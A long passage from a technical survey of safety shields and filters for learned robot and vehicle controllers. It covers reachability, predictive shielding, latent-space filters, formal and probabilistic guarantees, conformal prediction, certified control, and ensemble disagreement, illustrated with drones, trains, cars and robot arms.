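These methods work well for distances and speeds, but many operating rules concern order and timing, such as a ban on entering a zone before clearance arrives. Such rules can be written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators like "always" and "until", and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains how to turn them into a shield. Software converts each rule into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the history needed to check the rule, and combines it with a finite model of the surroundings. If a delivery drone must reach its target within 30 minutes, for example, the state has to include the minutes elapsed as well as the drone's position. A grid of 100 cells then becomes 3,100 states, one for each cell at each minute from 0 to 30.

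The combined model works like a two-player game in which the drone chooses an action and the environment chooses the outcome. As in the drone example in the first section, the algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states, building up a set D of dangerous ones:

D₀ = the unsafe states

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ, plus every state where, whatever the drone does, the environment can force it into Dₖ

The calculation stops when a pass adds nothing new to D. The shield then permits an action only if every possible outcome stays outside D. This method is the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation with V reduced to two values, safe and unsafe, and its running time is proportional to the size of the model.

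A shield that plans for the worst wind everywhere can be very restrictive, so some shields use probabilities instead. They set a threshold for the drone's risk of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps, and permit an action if the drone can still keep its risk below that threshold afterwards. In one simulation, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. With a threshold of zero, the drone learned to go the long way round a building. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings and kept slightly further from the walls than a drone without a shield.

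Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a shield that waits until the last moment to intervene can cause chatter, or leave the robot stuck at the edge of the safe set, never finishing its task. Their shield checks whether the robot's policy will stay safe for several steps. If it won't, the shield simulates both the robot and the shield's future interventions to choose a better action. In grid worlds, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best path.

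### Prior knowledge, computing cost and needless interventions

All four methods need a model of the machine and a definition of failure. The table lists their other requirements and drawbacks.

| Method | Also needed in advance | Cost as state variables are added | Main cause of needless intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | bounds on disturbances | grows exponentially before use; cheap in use | disturbances milder than assumed |
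| Model predictive shielding | a backup controller and its resting states | one simulation per cycle, so it grows slowly | a poor backup controller |
| Predictive safety filter | a terminal safe set and its controller | one optimisation per cycle, hard for nonlinear machines | a horizon too short to reach the terminal set |
| Temporal-logic shield | a finite model of the surroundings | grows with the number of states, which multiply | coarse cells and worst-case outcomes |

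In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) describe the predictive filter as doing computation while the machine is running instead of in advance. For a linear model with simple constraints, the optimisation is a quadratic program. For a nonlinear model it is generally nonconvex, so a solver can miss a solution that exists. Temporal-logic shields avoid that computation while the machine is running. The best can handle models with billions of states, but five variables with 100 values each already give ten billion.

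How often model predictive shielding intervenes depends mostly on the backup. If the car's backup braked at 3 m/s² instead of 6, the car would need 16.7 metres to stop from 10 m/s, so the shield would have to intervene more than 8 metres earlier. A backup that can only brake also rules out steering around an obstacle at the last moment, which a predictive filter that models steering could allow. Hsu and colleagues note that, given the best possible backup and the largest safe set, model predictive shielding intervenes no more than Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

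Miller and colleagues measured how much of a drawback such caution can be, using simulated vehicles that follow a leader. They compared two ways of switching between an untrusted controller and a safe one. The first computes all the states the untrusted controller could reach and switches to the safe controller if any of them is off limits. The second is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to use the untrusted controller as much as possible, with a heavy penalty for safety violations. Neither method violated safety in 100 randomised runs of each scenario.

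In cruise control, where Miller and colleagues had a formula for the recoverable states, the first method used the untrusted controller 19.5% of the time and the trained network used it 65.3%. For aircraft flying among obstacles, the first method used it 48% of the time and the network 89%. Much of the first method's intervention was therefore unnecessary in these runs. The network was also faster for the aircraft, taking less than 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with nearly 200 for the first method. But for a ground vehicle avoiding an obstacle, the first method used the untrusted controller more than the network did, 78% against 53%, because training had found a safe but suboptimal policy.

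The evidence for the network's safety is also weaker. Miller and colleagues prove that the best possible policy under their penalty is safe if a safe policy exists. Training only approximates that policy, so the proof does not cover the network they used, which has only been shown to pass its tests.

### Reachability in a learned world model

Engineers can write equations for a braking car but not for an open bag of sweets in a robot's grip, where a shield can instead learn the missing physics from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical model that gives an error range for each prediction. The shield accepts a command if the predicted paths under the backup controller, including their error ranges, lead back to a known safe region. This makes safety highly probable but not certain.

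Latent safety filters go further and learn the description of the state as well. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, start with a world model, a pair of neural networks trained on recordings of a robot. One network compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z. The other predicts the next latent state z′ after an action a. A third network, the failure classifier ℓ, learns from labelled images which latent states show a failure, such as sweets on the table. These networks take the place of f and g in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

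V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over a of the expected value of V(z′) }

In one experiment, z had 544 numbers, far too many to compute V on a grid, so the researchers trained another network to approximate V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. During operation, the filter predicts the latent state the proposed action would produce. If V is above a threshold in that state, the action goes ahead, and otherwise a learned safety policy takes over.

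Nakamura and colleagues first tried this on a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, where they could calculate the right answer. Using images and its heading, the car avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states that allowed an escape, compared with 246 for a version trained on the true state. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%. In one recorded sequence, it detected at step 14 that the blocks were going to fall, while the failure classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the blocks were already lying down.

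A real arm then lifted an open bag of Skittles. For a controller trained on risky demonstrations, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, but the arm still spilled sweets in about a quarter of runs. With a well-trained controller, the filter did not interfere.

A shield with a valid safety proof would not have a spill rate of one in four, but this method no longer has such a proof. Model predictive shielding is safe because the previous cycle's check was correct. Here the image compression, the prediction, the definition of failure and V are all learned, and an error in any of them can make the check wrong. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution for V would assure safety only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

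One test used a world model trained on recordings in which the car never turned right. The filter then classed states as unsafe if the only escape was a right turn. That error makes the filter too cautious. The opposite error, in which the world model predicts an escape that does not exist, would let the machine enter a state it cannot escape. *When World Models Lie* (2026) deals with such wrong predictions, and some other latent filters use an ensemble's uncertainty to detect them.

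### How many safe actions does a latent filter refuse?

Designers can compensate for a filter's errors by making it stricter, but it will then refuse more safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) reports figures for this trade-off. In its simulation, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze containing a randomly placed block that appears only in the camera images. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action counts as unsafe if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the action or the braking after it, so the filter has to learn the result of a model predictive shielding check.

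Mootz and colleagues compared three safety filters. The first puts a safety classifier on top of an ordinary world model. The second adds safety labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate image encoder on the safety labels. They set each filter's threshold using unsafe actions held back from training, so that the probability of accepting a new unsafe action would be at most 2%.

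| Design | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions due to the block accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Labels in the world model's training | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also got to 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all its runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the separate encoder, only 6% ended against a wall and 1% against the block. The ball touched the walls even less often with the other two filters, mainly because they stopped it before it got far.

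The first two designs did badly because their latent states had lost most of the information about the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model classified both scenes the same way in every pair. The filter with the separate encoder classified both correctly in 86% of pairs.

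They also measured this loss using what they call overlap. They grouped similar latent states and actions into cells, then calculated the percentage of safe actions that shared a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that treats all actions in a cell alike must reject at least those safe actions to reject every unsafe action in the data. The overlap was 96 to 97% for the ordinary world model and 44 to 46% for the separate encoder. The actual filters rejected far fewer safe actions because their classifiers can distinguish between actions in the same cell.

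The same kind of classifier still refused 25.9% of safe actions when it received the exact position of the ball and the block, so some refusals come from the classifier and the strict threshold rather than from lost information. When Mootz and colleagues allowed the filters to accept 20% of unsafe actions, all three designs refused only about 4% of safe ones.

The 2% limit is also an average over all unsafe actions, most of which involved walls. The filter on the ordinary world model met the limit overall but accepted 15.3% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. The results come from one maze and one world model. The researchers also calibrated the thresholds on random actions, so the limit does not strictly cover the actions a planner chooses.

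## What do the formal guarantees promise, and on what conditions?

Most safety guarantees for shields generalise the earlier argument for the simplest switching shield. The machine never leaves a safe set, whatever the learned controller proposes, if three conditions hold: the machine starts in the set, the shield's model correctly predicts where each command leads, and in every state of the set the shield has a command that keeps the machine inside. Control engineers call the set "robust control invariant" if each state has a command that keeps the machine inside under every disturbance within assumed bounds.

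### The proof, one control cycle at a time

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate the proof with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. In each control cycle, which lasts at most T seconds, the train either accelerates at rate A or brakes at rate B. From position x and speed v, it can still stop in time if

x + v²/(2B) ≤ e

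The shield lets the learned controller accelerate only if this would still hold after a full cycle of acceleration:

x + vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

Otherwise the train brakes. The proof is by induction over the cycles:

1. The first condition holds at the start, because the train starts in the safe set.
2. If it holds at the start of a cycle, it holds throughout the cycle. While the train brakes, every metre it covers shortens its stopping distance by a metre, so the left-hand side does not change. While it accelerates, the left-hand side grows until the end of the cycle, and the shield has already checked that final value.
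3. The condition therefore holds after any number of cycles. A stopping distance is never negative, so the train never passes e.

The hard part is finding a condition that survives step 2, which "the train has not passed e" would not.

### How each condition can fail

Suppose the train is travelling at 20 m/s, can accelerate at 0.5 m/s² and brake at 1 m/s², and has one-second control cycles. It needs 200 metres to stop, and the shield lets it accelerate if at least 230.4 metres remain. Suppose exactly that much remains, so there is no room for error.

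The shield needs a correct estimate of the train's state. If the speedometer reads 20 m/s but the train is moving at 21 m/s, the train accelerates when it should brake and overshoots by 22 metres. Designers can allow for a known error by using the highest speed consistent with the reading. That does not help when a vision system misses an obstacle, because the shield then calculates with the wrong value of e.

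The guarantee holds only if disturbances stay within the assumed bounds. On a 2% downhill slope, gravity cancels about a fifth of the braking, and the stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 200 to 249 metres. Each metre of travel then shortens the stopping distance calculated without the slope by less than a metre, so the braking half of step 2 fails.

The guarantee also requires the delay to be known. If a cycle takes two seconds instead of the one second the shield checked, the train accelerates for twice as long and overshoots by 31 metres.

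The guarantee holds only if the brakes work properly. With the brakes at half strength, the vehicle needs 400 metres to stop, and switching to the backup controller does not help because it uses the same brakes.

Finally, the proof treats e as fixed. If another train rolls backwards towards the shielded train, e moves, and the condition can fail even while the shielded train is standing still. This is why RSS, the following-distance rule, has to assume a limit on how hard the front car can brake.

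### The drone that responded too slowly

An underestimated delay is what undid the stopping proof for Lee's drone. The proof covers the first safety layer, which limits speed according to the free distance that the depth camera measures. The drone brakes gently at first, then harder, then gently again. If its peak deceleration is a, it covers 3v²/(4a) metres while braking, half as much again as it would with constant full braking. The permitted speed is the v that satisfies

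v × reaction time + 3v²/(4a) = free distance

With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, a peak deceleration of 5 m/s² and 6 metres of free space after safety margins, the drone can fly at up to about 5.1 m/s and still stop in time. It covers about 2 metres before it starts to brake and 4 metres while braking. The proof requires stationary obstacles, a limit on errors in measured depth, braking that begins within the reaction time, and a flight controller that follows the braking profile exactly.

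The tested system assumed a reaction time of at most 0.53 seconds, including 0.15 seconds for the flight controller to respond. In simulation, the drone had the 0.24-second delay mentioned earlier and then approached the commanded velocity with a lag of 0.5 seconds. Lee therefore states that the proof does not apply to the tested drone and treats the speed limit as a heuristic.

The lag adds as much stopping distance as half a second of flight at the initial speed. Replacing the assumed 0.15 seconds with the measured 0.74 raises the total reaction time to 1.12 seconds. With 6 metres free, the tested settings permit 4.8 m/s, but the drone could need 8.8 metres to stop from that speed. The corrected reaction time would permit only 3.6 m/s. The permitted speed is also too high near obstacles, even though it is lower there. With 1 metre free, the settings permit about 1.4 m/s, and stopping could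 take 1.8 metres.

Lee also proves an invariance result for the second layer, the shield with the 15-second memory. If the drone follows velocity commands exactly and the memory holds a single stationary point, the drone never gets closer to that point than the safety radius. The real shield handles up to 24 points one after another, and correcting the velocity for one can break the limit for another. It also doesn't account for obstacles the camera has never seen. The flight results in a later section are therefore the only evidence that the real shield works.

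### Guarantees with a probability

Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, point out that no shield can guarantee safety forever if random disturbances have no limit, because a large enough disturbance eventually comes and the probability of staying in a bounded region over infinite time is zero. Their shield learns the machine's dynamics from data but assumes bounded noise, and nobody can state a firm upper limit for every gust of wind.

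With unbounded noise, a guarantee needs a time limit as well as a probability. A drone that makes 30 decisions a second makes 108,000 an hour. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of failure and the failures are independent, the drone has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in an hour.

Risks can add up in the same way when a shield checks each action separately. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common kind of probabilistic shield, which blocks actions that raise the risk by more than a set factor, does not guarantee any limit on overall risk, because a controller can take several actions that each pass the check but together exceed the limit.

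There is also a proof that no shield can both enforce a limit on the probability of failure and leave alone every controller that already meets it. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and one that certainly destroys the robot, and the designers accept a 50% risk. A controller that chooses the destructive action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but one that chooses it in both always destroys the robot. The shield sees only the room the robot enters, so it has no information about what the controller would have done in the other. If it allows the destructive action in both rooms, the second kind of controller breaks the limit. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a controller that met the limit. Worst-case shields, which allow no risk of failure, don't have this problem, because a controller that already meets their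 standard never takes an action they would block.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that track the risk along the path so far. These shields enforce the limit and, in experiments, were significantly more permissive than other safe designs, although they can need large records of past decisions. With such a shield, a user can conclude that at most, say, 5% of missions will end in failure, provided the model's probabilities are right.

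### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not need a correct model. It uses a predictor's past errors to work out how large a margin to leave, and the predictor can be any neural network. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, apply it to a learned value function, which predicts the smallest safety margin the machine will have if a learned safety policy takes over. With 99 test states and a target of 95%, the method works like this:

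1. Engineers take one state from each of 99 runs that they did not use for training.
2. They simulate the safety policy from each state and record how far the network overestimated the margin. An underestimate counts as zero.
3. They sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 0.4 metres.
4. In operation, the shield subtracts 0.4 metres from every predicted margin. If the result is zero or less, the safety policy takes over.

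If a new state comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. With n recorded errors and an accepted error rate α, engineers use the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but the correction is then larger and the shield more cautious.

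The 95% is an average over possible sets of test states. For a single set of 99, the true figure is typically between about 93% and 97%.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new states would not change the probabilities. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the shield can break this assumption, because the corrected shield takes over earlier and the machine then visits different states from those in the test runs. They therefore add a second round of complete runs, with the finished shield and fresh starting states, and score each run by its smallest margin. A user can then conclude that a new run is safe with at least the chosen probability, if it starts under the same range of conditions. The guarantee would not cover snow, for example, if none of the runs included it.

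A guarantee may also limit how often a shield misses unsafe actions without limiting how often accidents happen. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to limit the probability that a robot's shield accepts a sequence of actions, given that the sequence would spill a bottle. A controller that constantly proposes such sequences can still spill often.

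Adaptive conformal inference, which *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies to safety filters, adjusts the correction as new errors come in and does not require exchangeability. But it limits only the average error rate over time. A 5% error rate over an hour allows three minutes of wrong predictions, which might all occur together, for example during a snowstorm.

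### Proofs that a computer checks

People make mistakes in proofs and in the programs based on them. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof. Feng and colleagues use KeYmaera X, a proof assistant designed for systems that combine software with continuous motion. Engineers can turn the verified rule for the train into a program that monitors a learned controller.

Their main contribution is a shield that becomes less cautious as it learns about the machine. Suppose the train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. The shield keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, and relies only on the braking that these bounds guarantee. If θ is at least 0.7 and φ at most 0.1 m/s², a braking command of 1 m/s² guarantees only 0.6 m/s², so the train needs 333 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05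 m/s², the guaranteed braking rises to 0.85 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 235 metres.

Engineers do the proof once, for all possible bounds, so the shield needs no new proof while the train is moving. Tighter bounds must never turn a safe state into an unsafe one, and the engineers must prove that each rule for updating the bounds is sound. Measurement noise can still make a bound wrong, with a small probability, so the overall guarantee is probabilistic.

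In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a verified fallback controller for aircraft. They combined it with a 2016 version of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The controller has seven vertical escape strategies. It does not override ACAS X as long as at least one of them would still work after another cycle, even if the pilot took five seconds to respond. If no strategy can guarantee separation, it picks the one with the largest worst-case vertical distance. The researchers proved the distance calculation correct in the proof assistant Coq and generated the program from the proof.

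One test of the controller used encounters in which the advice from ACAS X could lead a compliant pilot into a collision. When sensor noise stayed within the proof's assumptions, the controller prevented every near-collision. A second test added realistic tracking noise, while the controller still assumed perfect sensors. In one encounter, the horizontal distance to the other aircraft fell from 600 to 500 feet but appeared to grow from 50 to 800. The proof no longer applied with such noise, but adding the controller still cut near-collisions from about 90% of these encounters with ACAS X alone to about 45%. In a simulation of ordinary air traffic, where such situations are rare, the controller reduced the risk by only 3.6%.

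Genin, Dietrich and colleagues later adapted the design to a one-fifth-scale road vehicle among pedestrians and other vehicles (*A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*). They report significantly fewer collisions in difficult simulations.

Proof assistants force engineers to write down conditions that textbooks leave out. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) presents an open library in which every safety certificate comes with a theorem stating exactly when it implies invariance. However, no proof assistant can check whether a real train's brakes meet those conditions.

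### Keeping a shield valid as the machine changes

Brakes wear and vehicles carry different loads, so a shield that was correct at delivery can become wrong. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. For a vehicle with mass m, speed v and braking force F, the shield required the distance to each obstacle to exceed the braking distance, mv²/(2F). The researchers trained the controllers with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2, then varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the force from 0.5 to 3.5.

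When the shield kept the old values, the vehicle collided with obstacles, mostly when the brakes were weak or the mass was high. At the lowest braking force, the vehicle needed four times the stopping distance the shield assumed. Updating the shield's values removed all collisions at every setting tested. With weak brakes, the updated shield intervened more often, and retraining the learned controller made little difference in many cases.

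Stolz and colleagues propose linking the shield to the vehicle's other engineering models, so that a change to the mass or brakes in one model automatically updates the shield. This should work well for a redesign, but worn brakes are harder because someone has to notice the wear first. In the experiment, the simulator supplied the exact new values, whereas a real vehicle would have to measure them, as in the adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues.

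### Certified control

For cars, the hardest condition to meet is a correct state estimate, because working out what is on the road usually takes large neural networks that nobody can verify. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that a conventional monitor for cars cannot be "verifiable", "tolerant" and "sensitive" at once. A verifiable monitor is simple enough to prove correct, a tolerant one doesn't brake for no reason, and a sensitive one prevents collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

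Falling snow makes it hard to build a monitor that is both accurate and simple enough to verify. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, picks up snowflakes as well as cars. A simple monitor that brakes for every nearby reflection would stop for snow on an empty road. One that brakes only when reflections fill a tenth of the view could miss a motorcycle. Telling snow from motorcycles takes a sophisticated algorithm, which makes the monitor too complicated to verify. Jackson and colleagues say automatic emergency braking gives up sensitivity because it may brake too late. They expect RSS to be hard to verify because it relies on the car's full perception system.

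The proposed remedy requires the main controller to send the monitor a certificate with each command, containing lidar points that suggest the road is clear. The lidar signs its data electronically, so the controller can choose points but cannot invent them. The monitor checks that every point is farther away than the stopping distance, that the points reach all the edges of the lane, and that no gap between them is too wide. The controller can leave out snowflakes because enough points remain between them, but leaving out a car creates a gap wide enough for the monitor to reject the certificate.

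In the prototype, the monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller 2,162, including libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automated solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. On a one-tenth-scale race car, the monitor accepted certificates when confetti fell in front of the lidar and rejected them when the researchers altered the controller to ignore plastic cables representing fallen branches.

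The guarantee covers only obstacles that are both wider and taller than the permitted gaps, so a thin pole could go unnoticed. The monitor also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it still depends on the lidar. *Planning to Stop* (2026) applies the same separation of proposing and checking to robot motion. It states that its guarantee carries over to a real robot only if the controller carries out the certified plan and the calculated bounds on the motion are valid.

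Certified control also limits which learned controllers can be used. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands produces no evidence for a monitor to check, and Jackson and colleagues accept that their method does not suit such designs.

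## What does disagreement between learned experts measure?

Even when a network's output comes with no evidence that a monitor can check, engineers can train several such networks and compare their outputs. The meaning of a wide spread among these outputs depends on the source of the uncertainty.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or from things the sensors cannot detect. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) gives a road example of each. A car on an unfamiliar road layout has epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as it gains experience of similar roads. A car approaching a junction where a building blocks the view has aleatoric uncertainty, because no amount of training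 will reveal whether another car is behind the building.

An ensemble can help to separate the two. Suppose two networks predict whether a pedestrian will cross the road. If both give a 50% chance, they agree that the situation is unpredictable, which suggests aleatoric uncertainty. If one is certain that the pedestrian will cross and the other is certain of the opposite, the average is still 50%, but now the uncertainty is epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026) uses the same contrast between undecided networks and networks that are each sure of a different answer. The standard formula for it relies on entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50:50 prediction and 0 for a certain one:

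epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

The undecided pair scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the contradictory pair scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train each network to output a mean and a variance for numerical predictions such as distances. The ensemble's variance is the average of the networks' variances, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty, plus the variance of their means, which is the disagreement.

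### Why separately trained networks diverge

The deep ensemble of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues has five networks by default, all with the same design and training data. They differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. Training each network on its own random sample of the data made the results worse, probably because such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

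Where there is training data, it pulls all the networks towards the same output. Elsewhere, their starting values can survive. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this for linear models, and a tiny one is enough to show how it works. Suppose a model predicts a car's braking as

braking = w₁ × pedal position + w₂ × ice

where "ice" is 1 on an icy road and 0 otherwise, and all the training data come from dry roads. Training adjusts w₁ until the predictions fit. It never changes w₂, because w₂ has no effect on any prediction in the data. Five such models agree on dry roads, but on ice each adds its own random starting value.

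The size of the disagreement then depends on how the engineers chose the starting values. If these values have a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the predictions on ice will too. If the engineers start with values a tenth as large, the disagreement will also be a tenth as large, even though the models have no more training data about ice. This is a reason to treat disagreement as a score that needs calibration.

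Young also objects to the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data would remove. Another thousand hours on dry roads would not change w₂, whereas a single drive on ice might fix it. Disagreement can even vanish while the knowledge is still missing. In one experiment, the right answer depended on a hidden coin toss that the data contained no information about. The best prediction was 50:50, so all eight networks learned to give it, and their disagreement fell to about a thousandth of the true epistemic uncertainty.

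### Five proposed accelerations

The simplest measure of disagreement is the variance across the ensemble. If M experts propose the values a₁ to a_M, with mean ā, then

variance = (1/M) × Σ (aᵢ − ā)²

and the standard deviation is its square root. Suppose five experts propose accelerations of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and −2.8 m/s². The mean is 0.28 and the standard deviation 1.54. A car that followed the mean would gently speed up, even though one expert proposes firm braking. Without that expert, the standard deviation would be only 0.11.

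The large standard deviation shows that the experts disagree, but not which experts are right. The fifth expert may have detected a pedestrian that the others missed, or it may have mistaken a shadow for one. A majority vote would reject its output in both cases.

If all five experts propose +1.0 towards an obstacle that none of them has detected, the standard deviation is zero, as it would be if they all proposed +1.0 on an empty road. No formula that uses only the experts' outputs can distinguish the two situations. A stopping-distance check could distinguish them if the depth sensor registered the obstacle.

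Lee applies the variance formula to the drone's five forecasts of 256 numbers each, then divides the result by how much those numbers normally vary across training images. A value of 1 would mean that the five forecasts differ from one another as much as the numbers differ from image to image.

Some experts predict a whole distribution instead of a single value. Abouelazm and colleagues train a simulated car by reinforcement learning, with several output networks that each predict the range of total reward an action could bring. They compare two predictions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between matching percentiles:

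W = (1/n) × Σ |qᵢ − rᵢ|

Here qᵢ and rᵢ are the two networks' values at the i-th of n percentiles. The ensemble's disagreement is the average of W over all pairs of networks and all available actions. Suppose one network predicts rewards of 2, 5 and 8 at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and another predicts 4, 5 and 6. Both predictions have a mean of 5, so the variance of the means is zero, but W is 1.33. For single values, W is the absolute difference between them, and the average W over the ten pairs of proposed accelerations is 1.64 m/s².

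### When the experts agree and are wrong

Experts that share training data or a camera are prone to common-cause failures. Many also share an encoder, the part of a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers. Lee's five forecasting networks share one, as do the output networks of Abouelazm and colleagues.

Sharing weights also makes the experts more alike. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes how several output networks on one frozen encoder can learn nearly the same function, so adding more of them provides little information. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested an ensemble that shares most of its weights to save computation. On images of handwritten digits, it found almost no disagreement between the ensemble's members, even on unfamiliar inputs, whereas separately trained networks disagreed substantially.

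Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested whether disagreement within an ensemble with a shared encoder would rise when the physics changed. In their simulation, a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and three networks predict the next state from the last three camera frames. When the floor became slippery in the middle of a run, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual value, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times. A disagreement-based alarm that went off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Of all the changes tested, a change in lighting raised disagreement the most, to 1.13 times its usual value, although it did not affect how the block moved.

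The networks had learned to ignore the block's motion, which would have revealed that the floor was slippery. In the training data, friction never varied and the block moved only while the robot was pushing it, so the latest frame and the robot's action were nearly enough to predict the next frame. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the latest one, removing all visible motion, the prediction error changed by less than 3%, even on the slippery floor. Unlike the models in the braking example, which had an input for ice, these networks made no use of the evidence that the floor had changed, so that evidence could not make their predictions disagree. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help.

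The experiment covered one task and used only three networks, all trained far less than the public model they were based on. However, the public model also ignored the block's motion. Under familiar conditions, disagreement was a fair guide to difficulty. Its rank correlation with the error (1 if both rank the predictions in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead but only 0.22 at 15 steps. The gap between the predicted and actual next frame was a better sign of the slippery floor than disagreement was. It doubled when the floor changed, but it can be measured only after the robot has acted.

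### When disagreement is harmless

Suppose a branch lies in the middle of an empty road. Three experts propose passing 2 metres to the left of it and two propose passing 2 metres to the right. All five plans are safe, despite a large standard deviation of 1.96 metres. Their average is dangerous because it passes 0.4 metres left of the branch's centre and probably hits it.

A single expert can also vary between safe options. Many recent robot controllers produce an action by starting from random noise and moving it step by step along a learned velocity field. The same controller may pass on the left with one sample of noise and on the right with the next. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the controllers' velocity fields instead of their final actions. The method follows one controller from noise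 to action and measures at each step how differently another controller would have moved from the same point. The weighted sum of the squared differences estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Two controllers that both give left and right an equal chance should score close to zero.

In tests with three robot controllers, this measure had rank correlations of 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 with the robot's task failure rate, compared with 0.50, 0.33 and −0.12 for the plain distance between sampled actions. The method cannot help if each expert has learned only one of the two safe routes, because their distributions then actually differ.

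### Specialists and their router

Disagreement is normal in a mixture of experts, because the experts specialise. *GEMINUS* (Wan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses five experts for simulated driving, each trained only on scenes of one kind: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way or traffic signs. At a red light in one test, the traffic-sign expert stopped at the crossing while several others planned to drive through. An alarm based on the spread between these experts would go off often.

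GEMINUS measures the router's uncertainty instead. The router gives each of the N specialists a probability p, and the uncertainty U is the entropy of these probabilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

U = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln N

If U is below 0.5, the specialist with the highest probability drives. At 0.5 or above, the router gives control to a general expert trained on all the scenes. This expert is also a learned controller, not a simple backup controller.

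The formula can give a higher U when the router clearly favors one specialist than when it is split between two. If the router gives one specialist 80% and each of the other four 5%, U is 0.48. If it is split evenly between two specialists, such as overtaking and emergency braking, U is 0.43. A specialist drives in both cases, although in the second the choice between them is nearly arbitrary. An even split between three specialists gives 0.68 and triggers the handover.

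Wan and colleagues varied the threshold from 0, where the general expert always drives, to 1, where it almost never does, in steps of 0.1. The driving score rose until the threshold reached 0.5, then fell. At 0.5, the system scored 65.39 and succeeded on 37.73% of 220 test routes. A version without the general expert scored 62.38 and succeeded on 32.27%, or 12 fewer routes. The sweep used the same benchmark as the final results, so the best threshold might differ on other roads.

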